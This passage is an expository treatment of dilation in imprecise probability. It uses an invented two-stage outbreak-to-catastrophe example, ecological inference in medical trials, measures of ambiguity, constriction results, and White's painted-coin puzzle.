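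Dilation also depends on the kind of evidence. Wasserman and Seidenfeld considered an unknown rate between 0 and 1, such as the failure rate of a new device. They divided the interval into equal bands and gave each band the same exact probability, but left open how the probability was spread within a band. They then updated these probabilities on the result of a single trial, assuming that its chance of success equalled the unknown rate. With ten bands, each has a starting probability of 0.10. The probability of the band from 0.4 to 0.5 becomes about 0.074–0.109 after a success and about 0.093–0.130 after a failure, so it dilates. The band from 0.5 to 0.6 also dilates, but the other eight do not. With a hundred bands, still only the middle two dilate.

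## When does evidence about one stage widen the estimate for the whole chain?

Evidence about the first stage of a chain can dilate the probability of the whole catastrophe, even when everyone agrees on what the evidence means for the first stage. This can happen when the evidence may also bear on the second stage and nobody knows how. The two-stage catastrophe is enough to show this. The study described below is invented, and the calculations use its numbers for illustration. They are not results from the published papers.

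### A study of where outbreaks come from

As before, a dangerous outbreak (A) has a probability of 0.15 and grows into a global catastrophe (B) with probability 0.5, so the whole catastrophe (C) has a probability of 0.075. Suppose the threat comes from a laboratory strain in half of all years and from a strain carried by animals in the other half. A study will show which strain is next year's threat. E now stands for the finding that it is the laboratory strain, so P(E) = 0.5. Everyone agrees that an outbreak has a probability of 0.2 in a laboratory year and 0.1 in an animal year, which average to 0.15.

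A thousand years of this kind would contain, on average, 100 outbreaks of the laboratory strain and 50 of the animal strain. Of these 150 outbreaks, 75 would grow into catastrophes. The only evidence about growth is the pooled figure of 0.5, so nobody knows how the 75 divide between the two strains.

Let b1 be the probability that an outbreak of the laboratory strain grows into a catastrophe, P(B given A and E), and let b2 be the same probability for the animal strain, P(B given A and not E). The laboratory strain causes two-thirds of the outbreaks, since P(E given A) = 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.15 = 2/3. The pooled figure is therefore a weighted average:

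(2/3) × b1 + (1/3) × b2 = 0.5

If all 50 animal outbreaks grew, the other 25 of the 75 catastrophes would come from the 100 laboratory outbreaks, so b1 would be 0.25. If no animal outbreak grew, all 75 catastrophes would come from the laboratory outbreaks, so b1 would be 0.75. Therefore b1 can range from 0.25 to 0.75, and b2 from 0 to 1. The probability of C is 0.2 × b1 after E and 0.1 × b2 after "not E".

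| b1 | b2 | C, before | C, after E | C, after not E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0 |

Before the study, the probability of C is exactly 0.075. Afterwards it is 0.05–0.15 if the threat is the laboratory strain and 0–0.10 if it is the animal strain. Both ranges extend above and below 0.075, so the probability of C dilates. The probability of an outbreak stays exact, at 0.15 before the study and 0.2 or 0.1 after it.

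A researcher could easily miss this by updating only the first stage and multiplying 0.2 by the old figure of 0.5 to get 0.10. That calculation assumes that both strains are equally likely to grow into a catastrophe, and the pooled figure is not evidence that they are.

As with Walley's coin, no single function gives C its highest probability after both findings, since the last two columns add up to 0.15 in every row. Gong and Meng make a similar point in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* with a puzzle about three condemned prisoners, one of whom, chosen at random, will be pardoned. One prisoner asks a guard to name another who will die. Whichever name the guard gives, the prisoner's chance of a pardon goes from 1/3 to a range of 0 to 1/2, because nobody knows which name the guard would prefer if free to choose. But if the chance is 1/2 after one name, it is 0 after the other.

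### The same problem in medicine

Statisticians call the task of working out figures for groups from pooled figures "ecological inference". The limits on b1 follow from a formula that Duncan and Davis published in 1953, and which *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) applies to medical decisions. If p is the pooled figure and r1 and r2 are the two groups' shares, then

max(0, (p − r2) / r1) ≤ b1 ≤ min(1, p / r1)

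With p = 0.5, r1 = 2/3 and r2 = 1/3, the limits are 0.25 and 0.75, as above. Similarly, public records might give the share of people who are obese and the share who have cirrhosis of the liver, but not the rate of cirrhosis among obese people.

Doctors often face this problem when they learn one more thing about a patient. Manski (2018), in *Credible ecological inference for medical decisions with personalized risk assessment*, studied cases in which a doctor has a trustworthy risk figure for a broad group of patients but not for the narrower group a particular patient belongs to.

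The loss of precision can be almost total. Li, Litvin and Manski (2022), in *Partial Identification of Personalized Treatment Response with Trial-reported Analyses of Binary Subgroups*, used published results for 4,687 patients who took the diabetes drug empagliflozin. The trial report gave the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths separately by age, by sex and by blood sugar level. All six rates lay between 0.091 and 0.114. The report didn't give rates for combinations, such as men under 65 with lower blood sugar, or the number of patients in each combination. Based on the reported figures alone, the rate for any combination could be almost anywhere from 0 to 1.

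This is also dilation. Someone who knows only that a patient is a man would put his risk at 0.110, but after learning his age group and blood sugar level, whatever they are, that person could say almost nothing about the risk.

Gong and Meng describe every precise model as part of a larger one that includes variables nobody has yet considered. Adding such a variable makes the model imprecise if its connection with the others is unknown. In the outbreak example, that variable is the strain. The figures of 0.15 and 0.5 are exact as long as the model leaves out the strain, but the study is meant to identify the strain, so the model has to include it.

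### Removing all the ambiguity about the first stage

The study can dilate C even if it removes all the ambiguity about A. Suppose that nobody knows exactly how often the laboratory strain is the threat, so that P(E) lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The probability of an outbreak is then

P(A) = 0.2 × P(E) + 0.1 × (1 − P(E))

which runs from 0.14 to 0.16. With the pooled figure still at 0.5, the probability of C runs from 0.07 to 0.08. After the study, the probability of an outbreak is exactly 0.2 or exactly 0.1. Judged by the first stage alone, the study is a complete success.

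To find the new range for C, we can start with the function with P(E) = 0.4. A thousand years would then contain 80 laboratory outbreaks and 60 animal outbreaks, and 70 of the 140 would grow. If all 60 animal outbreaks grew, 10 of the 80 laboratory outbreaks would too, so b1 would be 0.125. If no animal outbreaks grew, b1 would be 70/80, or 0.875. With P(E) = 0.6, the same reasoning gives a narrower range for b1, from 1/3 to 2/3, because the laboratory strain makes up more of the pool. The widest limits for b1 therefore come from P(E) = 0.4, and b2 can still be anything from 0 to 1.

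| | Before | After E | After not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak (A) | 0.14–0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Catastrophe (C) | 0.07–0.08 | 0.025–0.175 | 0–0.10 |

The range for C becomes fifteen times as wide after one finding and ten times as wide after the other. So a narrower range for one stage, or even an exact figure, is not a reliable sign that the estimate for the whole chain has improved.

### How strongly must the second stage push back?

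Because C starts with an exact probability here, it dilates exactly when E raises its probability under one function and lowers it under another. E lowers the probability of C if

0.2 × b1 < 0.1 × b2

which means that b1 is less than half of b2. An outbreak is twice as likely in a laboratory year as in an animal year, so laboratory outbreaks must be less than half as likely to grow if E is to count against a catastrophe. For any other figures, the test is

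b1 / b2 < P(A given not E) / P(A given E)

Dilation requires at least one function that passes this reversal test and at least one for which the opposite inequality holds. The second kind is usually easy to find, since any function that treats the two strains alike qualifies. The credal set in the example contains both kinds, since functions with b1 below 0.375 pass the test and those with b1 above 0.375 do not.

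The effect of E on the whole chain is the product of its effects on the two stages:

P(C given E) / P(C) = [P(A given E) / P(A)] × [P(B given A and E) / P(B given A)]

The first factor is 0.20 / 0.15, or about 1.33, under every function. The second ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, so the product ranges from about 0.67 to 2. E therefore makes an outbreak more likely under every function, but makes a catastrophe more likely under some and less likely under others.

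Laboratory outbreaks could be less likely to grow if staff notice infections early and isolate the people affected, or more likely to grow if the laboratory keeps strains that spread unusually well.

In a longer chain, smaller shifts at each later stage can offset a change at the first. Anterola and colleagues used a six-stage chain for a biological attack. Suppose a finding doubled the probability of the first stage, but the conditional probability of each of the other five was about 13 percent lower after that finding than after the alternative. The doubling would cancel out, because 0.87 to the fifth power is about 0.5. Experts might dismiss each of those five shifts as too small to matter.

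### What rules out a reversal?

One way to prevent dilation is to limit how much the two strains can differ. Suppose experts are confident that b1 and b2 are within 0.2 of each other. Together with the pooled figure, this puts b1 between about 0.433 and 0.567, and b2 between about 0.367 and 0.633. The probability of C is then 0.087–0.113 after E and 0.037–0.063 after "not E". The first range lies above 0.075 and the second below it, so C does not dilate. Its probability still goes from an exact figure to a range, but people can tell from the study whether the risk is higher or lower than they thought. Any limit of up to 0.375 on the gap between b1 and b2 would prevent dilation here.

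Economists call this kind of limit a bounded-variation assumption. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* gives an example about 50-year-old men with high blood pressure. It might be credible that the probability of dying before 70 is higher for Black men than for white men in this group, but by no more than 0.2.

Li and colleagues assumed that rates in the diabetes trial differed by at most 0.05 between groups that differ in only one characteristic. This shrank the range for men under 65 with lower blood sugar from 0–1 to 0.060–0.133. Limits of 0.1 and 0.2 still gave useful upper bounds, but the lower bounds were mostly uninformative. Li and colleagues did not claim that doctors should believe the 0.05 limit. A tighter limit narrows the range more, but whether it is credible depends on the case, as *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) points out.

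Researchers sometimes have a good idea which group has the higher rate but not how much higher it is. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) uses such knowledge to narrow ranges without assuming how large the difference is. In a chain, this helps only if the direction is the right one.

| What experts know besides the pooled figure | C, after E | C, after not E | Does C dilate? |
|---|---|---|---|
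| Nothing | 0.05–0.15 | 0–0.10 | Yes |
| b1 and b2 differ by at most 0.2 | 0.087–0.113 | 0.037–0.063 | No |
| b1 is at least as high as b2 | 0.10–0.15 | 0–0.05 | No |
| b1 is at most as high as b2 | 0.05–0.10 | 0.05–0.10 | Yes |

In the third row, the laboratory strain is worse at both stages, so E can only raise the probability of C. In the last row, one strain causes more outbreaks, but its outbreaks are less likely to grow. The experts agree on the direction of the evidence at each stage, yet the probability of C still dilates because the two effects are opposed and nobody knows which is larger.

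### When the first stage screens off the evidence

Some evidence about the first stage has no bearing on the second. Suppose an alarm replaces the study. It sounds before two-thirds of all outbreaks, whichever strain causes them, and in about 47 percent of years without an outbreak, which amounts to half of all years. As with the study, the probability of an outbreak is 0.2 if the alarm sounds and 0.1 if it does not. But because the alarm does not depend on the strain, outbreaks that follow it are no more or less likely to grow than others. The probability of C therefore becomes exactly 0.10 if the alarm sounds and exactly 0.05 if it does not.

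The first stage screens off the evidence here. Once it is clear that an outbreak has occurred, knowing whether the alarm sounded makes no further difference to the probability that it grows. If this is true under every function in the credal set, and if every function also treats E as evidence for A, C cannot dilate. For any function p in the set,

p(C given E) = p(A given E) × p(B given A) ≥ p(A) × p(B given A) = p(C)

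The first equality uses screening off, and the inequality uses the agreed direction. No function's probability for C falls after E, so the lower probability of C cannot fall. C therefore cannot dilate, because dilation requires the lower probability to fall. The proof holds however wide the ranges for A and B are. It also works if E makes B more likely, which is why C did not dilate in the third row of the table above.

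The proof requires both conditions, and the study satisfied only the second. When only the first holds, dilation of the first stage can carry over to the whole chain, as it can for the two analysts who read accident reports in opposite ways. If both keep the probability of growth at 0.5 whatever the reports show, a rise in reports moves their probabilities for C from 0.075 to 0.10 for one and 0.05 for the other.

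Screening off also doesn't guarantee a narrower range. If the pooled figure were 0.2–0.8 and the alarm sounded, the range for C would go from 0.03–0.12 to 0.04–0.16. If the alarm stayed silent, it would go to 0.02–0.08. This is one-outcome widening, which occurs here because a larger probability of A multiplies the same range for B.

### Why comparing ranges is not enough

Experts can't establish screening off just by checking that the range for the second stage stays the same after each finding. A finding is "epistemically irrelevant" to an event if it leaves the event's lower and upper probabilities unchanged, but the two can still be dependent under some of the functions in the credal set. Pedersen and Wheeler stress that credal sets differ in this way from a single probability function, for which an unchanged probability does mean independence.

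Three experts agree that E has a probability of 0.5 and that an outbreak is twice as likely after E as after "not E".

| | First expert | Second expert | Third expert | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.09–0.24 |
| A, after E | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12–0.32 |
| A, after not E | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06–0.16 |
| B given A, before | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3–0.9 |
| B given A, after E | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3–0.9 |
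| B given A, after not E | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3–0.9 |
| C, before | 0.072 | 0.075 | 0.081 | 0.072–0.081 |
| C, after E | 0.096 | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.060–0.108 |
| C, after not E | 0.048 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.048–0.090 |

C dilates because the second expert thinks that laboratory outbreaks are only a third as likely to grow as animal ones. The range for B given A doesn't show this difference, because the other two experts set its ends, and it stays at 0.3–0.9 whatever the study finds. A report that listed only the ranges for each stage would therefore make the study seem irrelevant to growth.

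Researchers have found the same difficulty in credal networks, which are diagrams that attach a credal set to each variable. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) distinguishes epistemic independence from strong independence. *Inference with Seperately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) defines a conditional form of strong independence that comes close to screening off. This form requires independence at every corner of the credal set, where a corner is a function that is not an average of others in the set. Checking the corners is enough for the proof above, because averaging them never moves an event's probability outside the range they span.

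The choice between these definitions can determine whether dilation occurs. *Epistemic irrelevance in credal nets* (2010) describes a chain of three variables in which someone already knows the second and wants to estimate the first. Learning the third as well does not change that estimate under strong independence, but it typically dilates the probability of the first under the weaker notion of epistemic irrelevance.

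### Why certainty about the first stage cannot dilate the whole

Learning outright whether an outbreak occurs cannot dilate C, because C cannot happen without one. If there is an outbreak, the probability of C becomes the probability that an outbreak grows. With a pooled figure of 0.2–0.8, the range for C would widen considerably, from 0.03–0.12 to 0.2–0.8, but again under only one of the two outcomes.

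Because C cannot occur without A, C is never more probable than A. C dilates only if its upper probability rises after every finding, so every finding must leave the upper probability of A above the old upper probability of C. In the outbreak example, a study cannot dilate C if one of its findings would reduce the probability of an outbreak to 0.075 or less.

The next table compares studies of different strengths. In each case, the two findings are equally likely, the pooled figure is 0.5, and nothing else is known about b1 and b2.

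| A, after E | A, after not E | C, after E | C, after not E | Does C dilate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0–0.15 | 0–0.15 | Yes |
| 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.03–0.15 | 0–0.12 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05–0.15 | 0–0.10 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10–0.15 | 0–0.05 | No |

Weaker evidence about the first stage produces wider ranges for the whole chain. The ranges are widest when a study shows which strain is the threat but doesn't change the probability of an outbreak. The strongest study in the table prevents dilation even though it leaves b2 completely unknown, because there are too few animal outbreaks for their outcomes to affect the estimate much.

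This protection is much weaker when the second stage is rare, as it usually is in estimates of catastrophic risk. If the pooled figure were 1 in 10,000, as in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation, the probability of C would start at 1.5 in 100,000. After the original study, it would range from 0 to 3 in 100,000, whichever strain was the threat. A far stronger study that moved the probability of an outbreak to 0.29 or 0.01 would produce the same ranges. Even 0.01 is hundreds of times the old probability of C, so the limit set by A has no effect. The upper end doubles because either strain could account for all the catastrophes, and each strain is the threat in only half of all years.

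These extreme ranges assume that experts know nothing about how the strains differ. For the stronger study, a reversal would require animal outbreaks to be more than 29 times as likely as laboratory ones to end in catastrophe, and experts might well be able to rule that out.

### What if the second stage was uncertain to begin with?

An exact pooled figure is unusual, so the next table shows whether the result depends on having one. Only the pooled figure varies, and an outbreak again has a probability of 0.15 before the original study and 0.2 or 0.1 after it.

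| Pooled figure for B given A | C, before | C, after E | C, after not E | Does C dilate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.05–0.15 | 0–0.10 | Yes |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.06–0.09 | 0.02–0.18 | 0–0.10 | Yes |
| 0.2–0.8 | 0.03–0.12 | 0–0.20 | 0–0.10 | No |

With a pooled figure of 0.4–0.6, b1 can range from 0.1 to 0.9, and C still dilates. With 0.2–0.8, C does not dilate, because its upper probability starts at 0.12 and after "not E" cannot exceed the probability of an outbreak, which is then 0.10. Dilation stops once the upper end of the pooled figure reaches two-thirds, because the upper probability of C is then already 0.10 before the study.

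But the study is no more helpful in the last row, even though the result there does not count as dilation. The range for C is 0.09 wide before the study, 0.20 after E and 0.10 after "not E", so the experts know in advance that their range will be wider whatever the study finds.

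## How should a change in ambiguity be measured, and can a study guarantee narrowing?

A range of probabilities can become much wider by one measure and stay the same by another. Suppose a dangerous outbreak has a probability of exactly 0.01, and the probability that it grows into a global catastrophe lies anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. The probability of the whole catastrophe then runs from 0.001 to 0.009. Once an outbreak has occurred, it runs from 0.1 to 0.9. The difference between the upper and lower probabilities grows a hundredfold, from 0.008 to 0.8, but the upper probability is nine times the lower one both before and after.

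This is one-outcome widening, not dilation. In 99 cases out of 100 no outbreak occurs, so C is impossible and its range shrinks to 0. An outbreak widens the range, but the new range lies entirely above the old one. The average width stays the same, since 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.008.

### Width, ratio and odds

The ratio stays at 9 because all the ambiguity comes from the second stage. Multiplying both ends of a range by a known probability narrows the range but doesn't change the ratio, so if an outbreak is unlikely, the width can be small even when growth is very ambiguous. In a longer chain, if the estimates for the stages can vary freely within their ranges, the ratio for the whole chain is the product of the ratios for the stages, which makes it easy to see which stage contributes most to the ambiguity.

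Width is more useful than the ratio for calculating expected losses. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is between $0.1 billion and $0.9 billion before the outbreak and between $10 billion and $90 billion once it has occurred. The ratio does not show this difference. A wider range can still make a decision easier. A programme that costs $0.5 billion and would stop any outbreak from growing is worth its price if C has a probability above 0.005. Only some of the functions in the credal set give C a probability that high before the outbreak, but all of them do afterwards.

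The ratio has no finite value when the lower probability is 0, as happened after one finding in the study of laboratory and animal strains. It also depends on whether we consider a catastrophe or its absence. The probability of no catastrophe runs from 0.991 to 0.999 before the outbreak, a ratio of about 1.01, and from 0.1 to 0.9 afterwards, a ratio of 9. The ratio of the upper odds to the lower odds avoids this second problem because it is the same for an event and its opposite.

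The next table compares the three measures for this catastrophe and for the three doctors who tested a laboratory worker.

| | Range | Width | Upper / lower probability | Upper / lower odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, before | 0.001–0.009 | 0.008 | 9 | 9.1 |
| Catastrophe, after an outbreak | 0.1–0.9 | 0.8 | 9 | 81 |
| Infection, before the test | 0.20–0.80 | 0.60 | 4 | 16 |
| Infection, after a positive test | 0.69–0.97 | 0.28 | 1.4 | 16 |
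| Infection, after a negative test | 0.03–0.31 | 0.28 | 11.4 | 16 |

The width of the doctors' range of probabilities shrinks whatever the test shows, but the ratio of the highest probability to the lowest grows after a negative result. The ratio of their odds never changes, because they agree on the test's accuracy, so a given result multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. Density ratio sets, which never dilate, behave the same way.

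### How much does a range dilate?

Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1994), in *The Extent of Dilation of Sets of Probabilities*, measured dilation by absolute width, and they returned to the subject in 1997. When a list of findings dilates C, the extent of dilation is

the smallest value, over all findings E, of (width of C given E) − (width of C)

The extent of dilation is the loss of precision that someone can be sure of before the study begins. It is 1 for Walley's coin tosses, the largest possible value, and 0.10 for the original study of the two strains. For the two analysts who started at 0.13 and 0.17, the width rises from 0.04 to 0.06 if laboratories report more accidents and to 0.14 if they do not. The extent is the smaller increase, 0.02, although the width could grow by 0.10.

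The measure can make dilation of a small risk look trivial. When only 1 in 10,000 outbreaks grew into a catastrophe, the study of the two strains doubled the highest estimate for C, but the extent of dilation was just 0.00003.

A positive value also does not prove that dilation has occurred. With a pooled figure of 0.2–0.8, the same study was certain to widen the range for C by at least 0.01, but it did not dilate C.

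### The largest disagreement about any event

Dilation concerns a single event, but a person may care about many. In his comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's work, Goutis asked whether an overall measure of uncertainty could also rise after every possible outcome. They replied that it was an excellent question, but they had no answer at the time.

Stewart and Nielsen studied one such measure in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*. The measure is the largest difference between the upper and lower probabilities of any single event, which is also the most that any two probability functions in the credal set differ on any event. If this number rises after every possible finding, the findings "distend" the set.

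Stewart and Nielsen chose this measure because David Blackwell and Lester Dubins had used it in a 1962 theorem about how opinions merge. Roughly, if two people agree about which events have zero probability, each is certain that enough shared evidence will bring their opinions as close together as anyone likes. Stewart and Nielsen showed that dilation and distention can each occur without the other, and can also occur together, so dilation is not the opposite of merging, although other researchers had described it that way.

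Their example of dilation without distention is the fair coin toss that dilated the probability of the statement X from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.1 to 0.9. The two people already disagreed by 0.8 about the event G before the toss, and after either result their largest disagreement about any event is still 0.8.

To illustrate distention without dilation, we can apply their numbers to a hypothetical leak from one of four laboratories. An investigation will show whether the leak came from the first two or the last two.

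| Source of the leak | First person, before | Second person, before | First person, after | Second person, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Laboratory 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Laboratory 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Laboratory 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The "after" columns assume that the investigation points to the pair containing that laboratory. The two people's largest disagreement starts at 0.10 and rises to about 0.17 if the investigation points to the first pair, or to about 0.11 if it points to the second. But the larger disagreement is about laboratories 1 and 2 in one case and laboratories 3 and 4 in the other. Stewart and Nielsen report that no list of findings dilates any event in this example.

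Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the opposite result on the same numbers. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between two people's probabilities, using the first person's probabilities as weights. Here it falls from about 0.069 to 0.057 after one finding and to 0.035 after the other. So whichever finding the investigation produces, the two people end up further apart by one standard measure and closer together by another. Stewart and Nielsen think there may be good reasons to prefer their own measure, but they advise caution in drawing general lessons.

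Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, define a family of overall measures of ambiguity that compares lower and upper probabilities across many quantities at once. They tested the approach on classification programs that can withhold an answer when uncertainty is high, and it performed well even when there were too many categories for some older measures to be practical.

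### Narrow ranges based on little evidence

None of these numbers measures how much evidence someone has. As with the well-tested coin and the unknown one, someone who knows nothing about a die may use its symmetry alone to give each face the same precise probability as someone who has established that the die is fair. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) calls it unacceptable to treat two such different situations alike.

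A group can also produce a narrow range by averaging. Suppose that, before anyone tests the laboratory worker, each of the three doctors adopts a weighted average of all three opinions, giving a weight of one half to their own and one quarter to each of the others. Their probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 become 0.425, 0.5 and 0.575, so the range is a quarter of its original width. Each further round divides the width by four again, and all three probabilities approach 0.5 without the doctors learning anything more about the worker.

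The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed this model of consensus in 1974. In *Constriction for sets of probabilities*, Michele Caprio and Teddy Seidenfeld use it to show how a range can shrink without anyone conditioning on evidence. They treat the other members' opinions as new evidence for each person, which is reasonable if the doctors have seen different records. But if the doctors have all read the same file, their agreement adds very little.

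Caprio and Seidenfeld also discuss the maximum entropy rule, which selects the function that spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow. In the study of the two strains, this rule assigns laboratory and animal outbreaks the same probability of growing, which removes the dilation without any evidence about how the strains differ.

### Can every new range lie inside the old one?

Some studies are certain to widen a range, but no study with finitely many possible findings can guarantee that conditioning will put the new range strictly inside the old one. Such a study can't even guarantee that the bottom of the range will rise.

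To prove this, let m be the smallest of the new lower probabilities of C. If the bottom of the range rose after every finding, m would be above the old lower probability, so some function p in the credal set would have p(C) < m. But the same function would have p(C given E) ≥ m for every finding E. If the findings are E1 to En, the law of total probability then gives

p(C) = p(E1) × p(C given E1) + … + p(En) × p(C given En) ≥ m

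which contradicts p(C) < m. At least one finding must therefore lower the bottom of the range or leave it where it was. By the same argument, at least one must raise the top or leave it where it was.

These can be different findings. For the doctors, a negative test lowers the bottom of the range from 0.20 to 0.03, and a positive test raises the top from 0.80 to 0.97. Both results still narrow the range, from a width of 0.60 to 0.28, because the two new ranges move apart. Caprio and Seidenfeld write that at least one finding must produce a range that contains the old one, but this doesn't follow from their theorem, and the doctors' case is a counterexample.

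A study can guarantee a smaller width only if the functions in the credal set disagree about how likely its findings are. The first doctor gives a positive test a probability of 0.26, and the third gives it 0.74. Suppose instead that every function gives each finding the same probability. The function with the highest probability for C is an average of its own updated probabilities, none of which can exceed the new upper probability for that finding. So

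upper P(C) ≤ average of the new upper probabilities

and, in the same way,

lower P(C) ≥ average of the new lower probabilities

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the average new width is at least as large as the old one. The two analysts who started at 0.11 and 0.19 agreed that a rise in accident reports had a probability of 1/2. Their range was 0.08 wide and became either 0.02 or 0.18 wide, an average of 0.10. The original study of the two strains could not have guaranteed a smaller width either, because everyone agreed that each strain was the threat in half of all years.

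### When constriction is possible

Gong and Meng argue in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* that guaranteed narrowing would be at least as disturbing as dilation. If every possible finding would rule out the same probabilities, a person could rule them out just by imagining the study, as if knowledge were "created out of thin air".

Caprio and Seidenfeld identify two conditions that limit such narrowing, or constriction. With finitely many possible findings, conditioning cannot constrict a range. If functions in the set reach both ends of the range, then even with infinitely many possible findings, the new ranges cannot all lie within a fixed smaller range inside the old one. Both results assume that the law of total probability holds for infinite as well as finite lists of findings.

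The exception they construct has infinitely many findings and a credal set whose probabilities for C lie strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. Each finding gives C the same probability under every function in the set, a fraction such as 0.41 or 0.573, so the range always collapses to a single point inside the old one. The endpoints are excluded because a function that started at exactly 0.4 would have to rise after every finding, which would violate the law of total probability. The possible results come arbitrarily close to 0.4 and 0.6, so the study cannot guarantee a result between, say, 0.45 and 0.55.

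If the law of total probability can fail for infinite lists of findings, conditioning can narrow a range of probabilities to a single value whatever the finding. In another of their examples, the functions' initial probabilities cover every value strictly between 0 and 1, and each of the infinitely many findings moves them all to exactly 1/2. A real study has finitely many possible results, since instruments report only so many digits, so researchers can't use either exception to guarantee constriction.

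The result also distinguishes reaching agreement by averaging from reaching it by conditioning. In a model by the economist Robert Aumann, people start with the same opinion and receive different private information. They then tell each other their probabilities and condition on what they hear until they agree. Caprio and Seidenfeld point out that the final figure cannot always fall strictly between the lowest and highest opinions they held before talking. The three doctors could guarantee such a figure by averaging their opinions, but not by conditioning on each other's.

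## Is dilation an error, and can it be avoided?

Dilation follows from keeping every probability function that fits the evidence and updating each one by conditioning. Some critics think it is a mistake to keep them all and want to return to single probabilities. Others would keep the ranges but update them differently. The best-known criticism is White's puzzle about a painted coin.

### White's painted coin

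A player has no idea whether some statement G is true, but a friend knows. The friend takes a fair coin and writes "G" on one side and "not G" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Paint hides the original markings, so the player can't tell which side is heads. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with "G" facing up.

"G" is on the heads side if G is true and on the tails side if G is false, so the player has learned that the coin landed heads if and only if G is true. If "not G" had come up, the player would have learned that the coin landed heads if and only if G is false.

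Let g be the probability of G. The toss is fair and has nothing to do with whether G is true, so "heads and G" has probability g/2, and "tails and not G" has probability (1 − g)/2. These are the two cases in which "G" faces up, so that happens with probability 1/2 whatever g is. Conditioning then gives

P(heads given "G" up) = (g/2) / (1/2) = g

P(heads given "not G" up) = 1 − g

The player knows nothing about G, so g can be anything from 0 to 1. The probability of heads therefore widens from exactly 1/2 to the range 0 to 1, whichever side faces up. Someone who uses single probabilities and sets g at 1/2, because nothing favours either answer, would keep the probability of heads at 1/2 throughout.

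White's argument against ranges can be stated using the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Under this principle, people who know what they will think later, after learning more and reasoning well, should think it now. Before the toss, the player knows that the range for heads will soon be 0 to 1, so the player should adopt that range at once. But David Lewis's Principal Principle requires people to match their probabilities to the chances they know, and the player knows the coin is fair, so the probability of heads should be 1/2. In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern describe this as a conflict between two rules that most philosophers in the field accept. Someone who represents ignorance of G by a range and updates by conditioning has to break one of them.

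### Is the writing on the coin evidence about the toss?

White also thought it wrong to treat the writing as evidence about the toss. The player knows nothing about G, so it is hard to see how a link between G and the coin could be evidence about how the coin landed.

James Joyce, a philosopher who defends imprecise probabilities, replied that the writing is "highly evidentially relevant", in a passage that Pedersen and Wheeler quote. If g is 0.9, seeing "G" is strong evidence of heads, and if g is 0.1, it is equally strong evidence of tails. Not knowing g gives the player a reason to be unsure how the writing bears on the toss, but no reason to treat the two as independent.

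The philosophers Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum argued in 2015 that the puzzle feels strange because people have poor intuitions about "if and only if". Suppose the player knows that g is exactly 0.9, so no ranges are involved. When "G" comes up, ordinary conditioning raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.9 and leaves the probability of G at 0.9. The writing can therefore be evidence about a fair coin whether or not anyone uses ranges. Many people would expect the probability of G to change and the probability of heads to stay the same, since the coin is the thing they understand best.

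### Must people adopt the range they expect to have?

The reflection argument is harder to answer. Joyce replies that the player's two possible later opinions differ, even though they have the same range. If "G" comes up, every function in the credal set gives heads the same probability as G, so the player would regard a bet on heads as exactly as good as a bet on G. If "not G" comes up, every function gives heads the same probability as not G, so the player would regard a bet on heads as exactly as good as a bet against G. In Joyce's words, there is "no single belief state" about heads that the player will hold either way. The player can't adopt the later opinion in advance, because the player doesn't yet know which one it will be.

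This reply depends on treating the whole credal set, not just the range, as the player's opinion. The three doctors also needed more than their range to update, so this assumption is not a special excuse for dilation.

Joyce prefers a version of reflection that applies to expectations shared by all the functions. The player satisfies it because under every function the two possible later probabilities of heads, g and 1 − g, average to 1/2, as in Walley's example.

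Eva and Stern are not sure that this settles the matter, and still find the original principle somewhat appealing. If people know they will later have no view on whether heads is more likely than tails, that seems to be a reason to have no view now, even if they don't know other details of their later opinion.

But a friend could plan White's game with any fair coin and any statement the player knows nothing about. A player following this advice would then have to give up a well-founded probability of 1/2 before learning anything, merely because the friend had announced the game. Giving up a known chance in this way seems worse than expecting one's range to widen later.

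### Three kinds of independence

Pedersen and Wheeler think that White and Joyce are each half right. In their view, the dispute arises because "independent" has several meanings when applied to credal sets. They distinguish three, from weakest to strongest.

| Relation between X and F | What it requires |
|---|---|
| F is epistemically irrelevant to X | Learning F or "not F" leaves the lower and upper probabilities of X unchanged |
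| X and F are epistemically independent | Each is epistemically irrelevant to the other |
| X and F are completely stochastically independent | P(X and F) = P(X) × P(F) under every function in the set |

For a credal set, each relation implies the ones above it in the table but not the ones below. Irrelevance can hold in only one direction.

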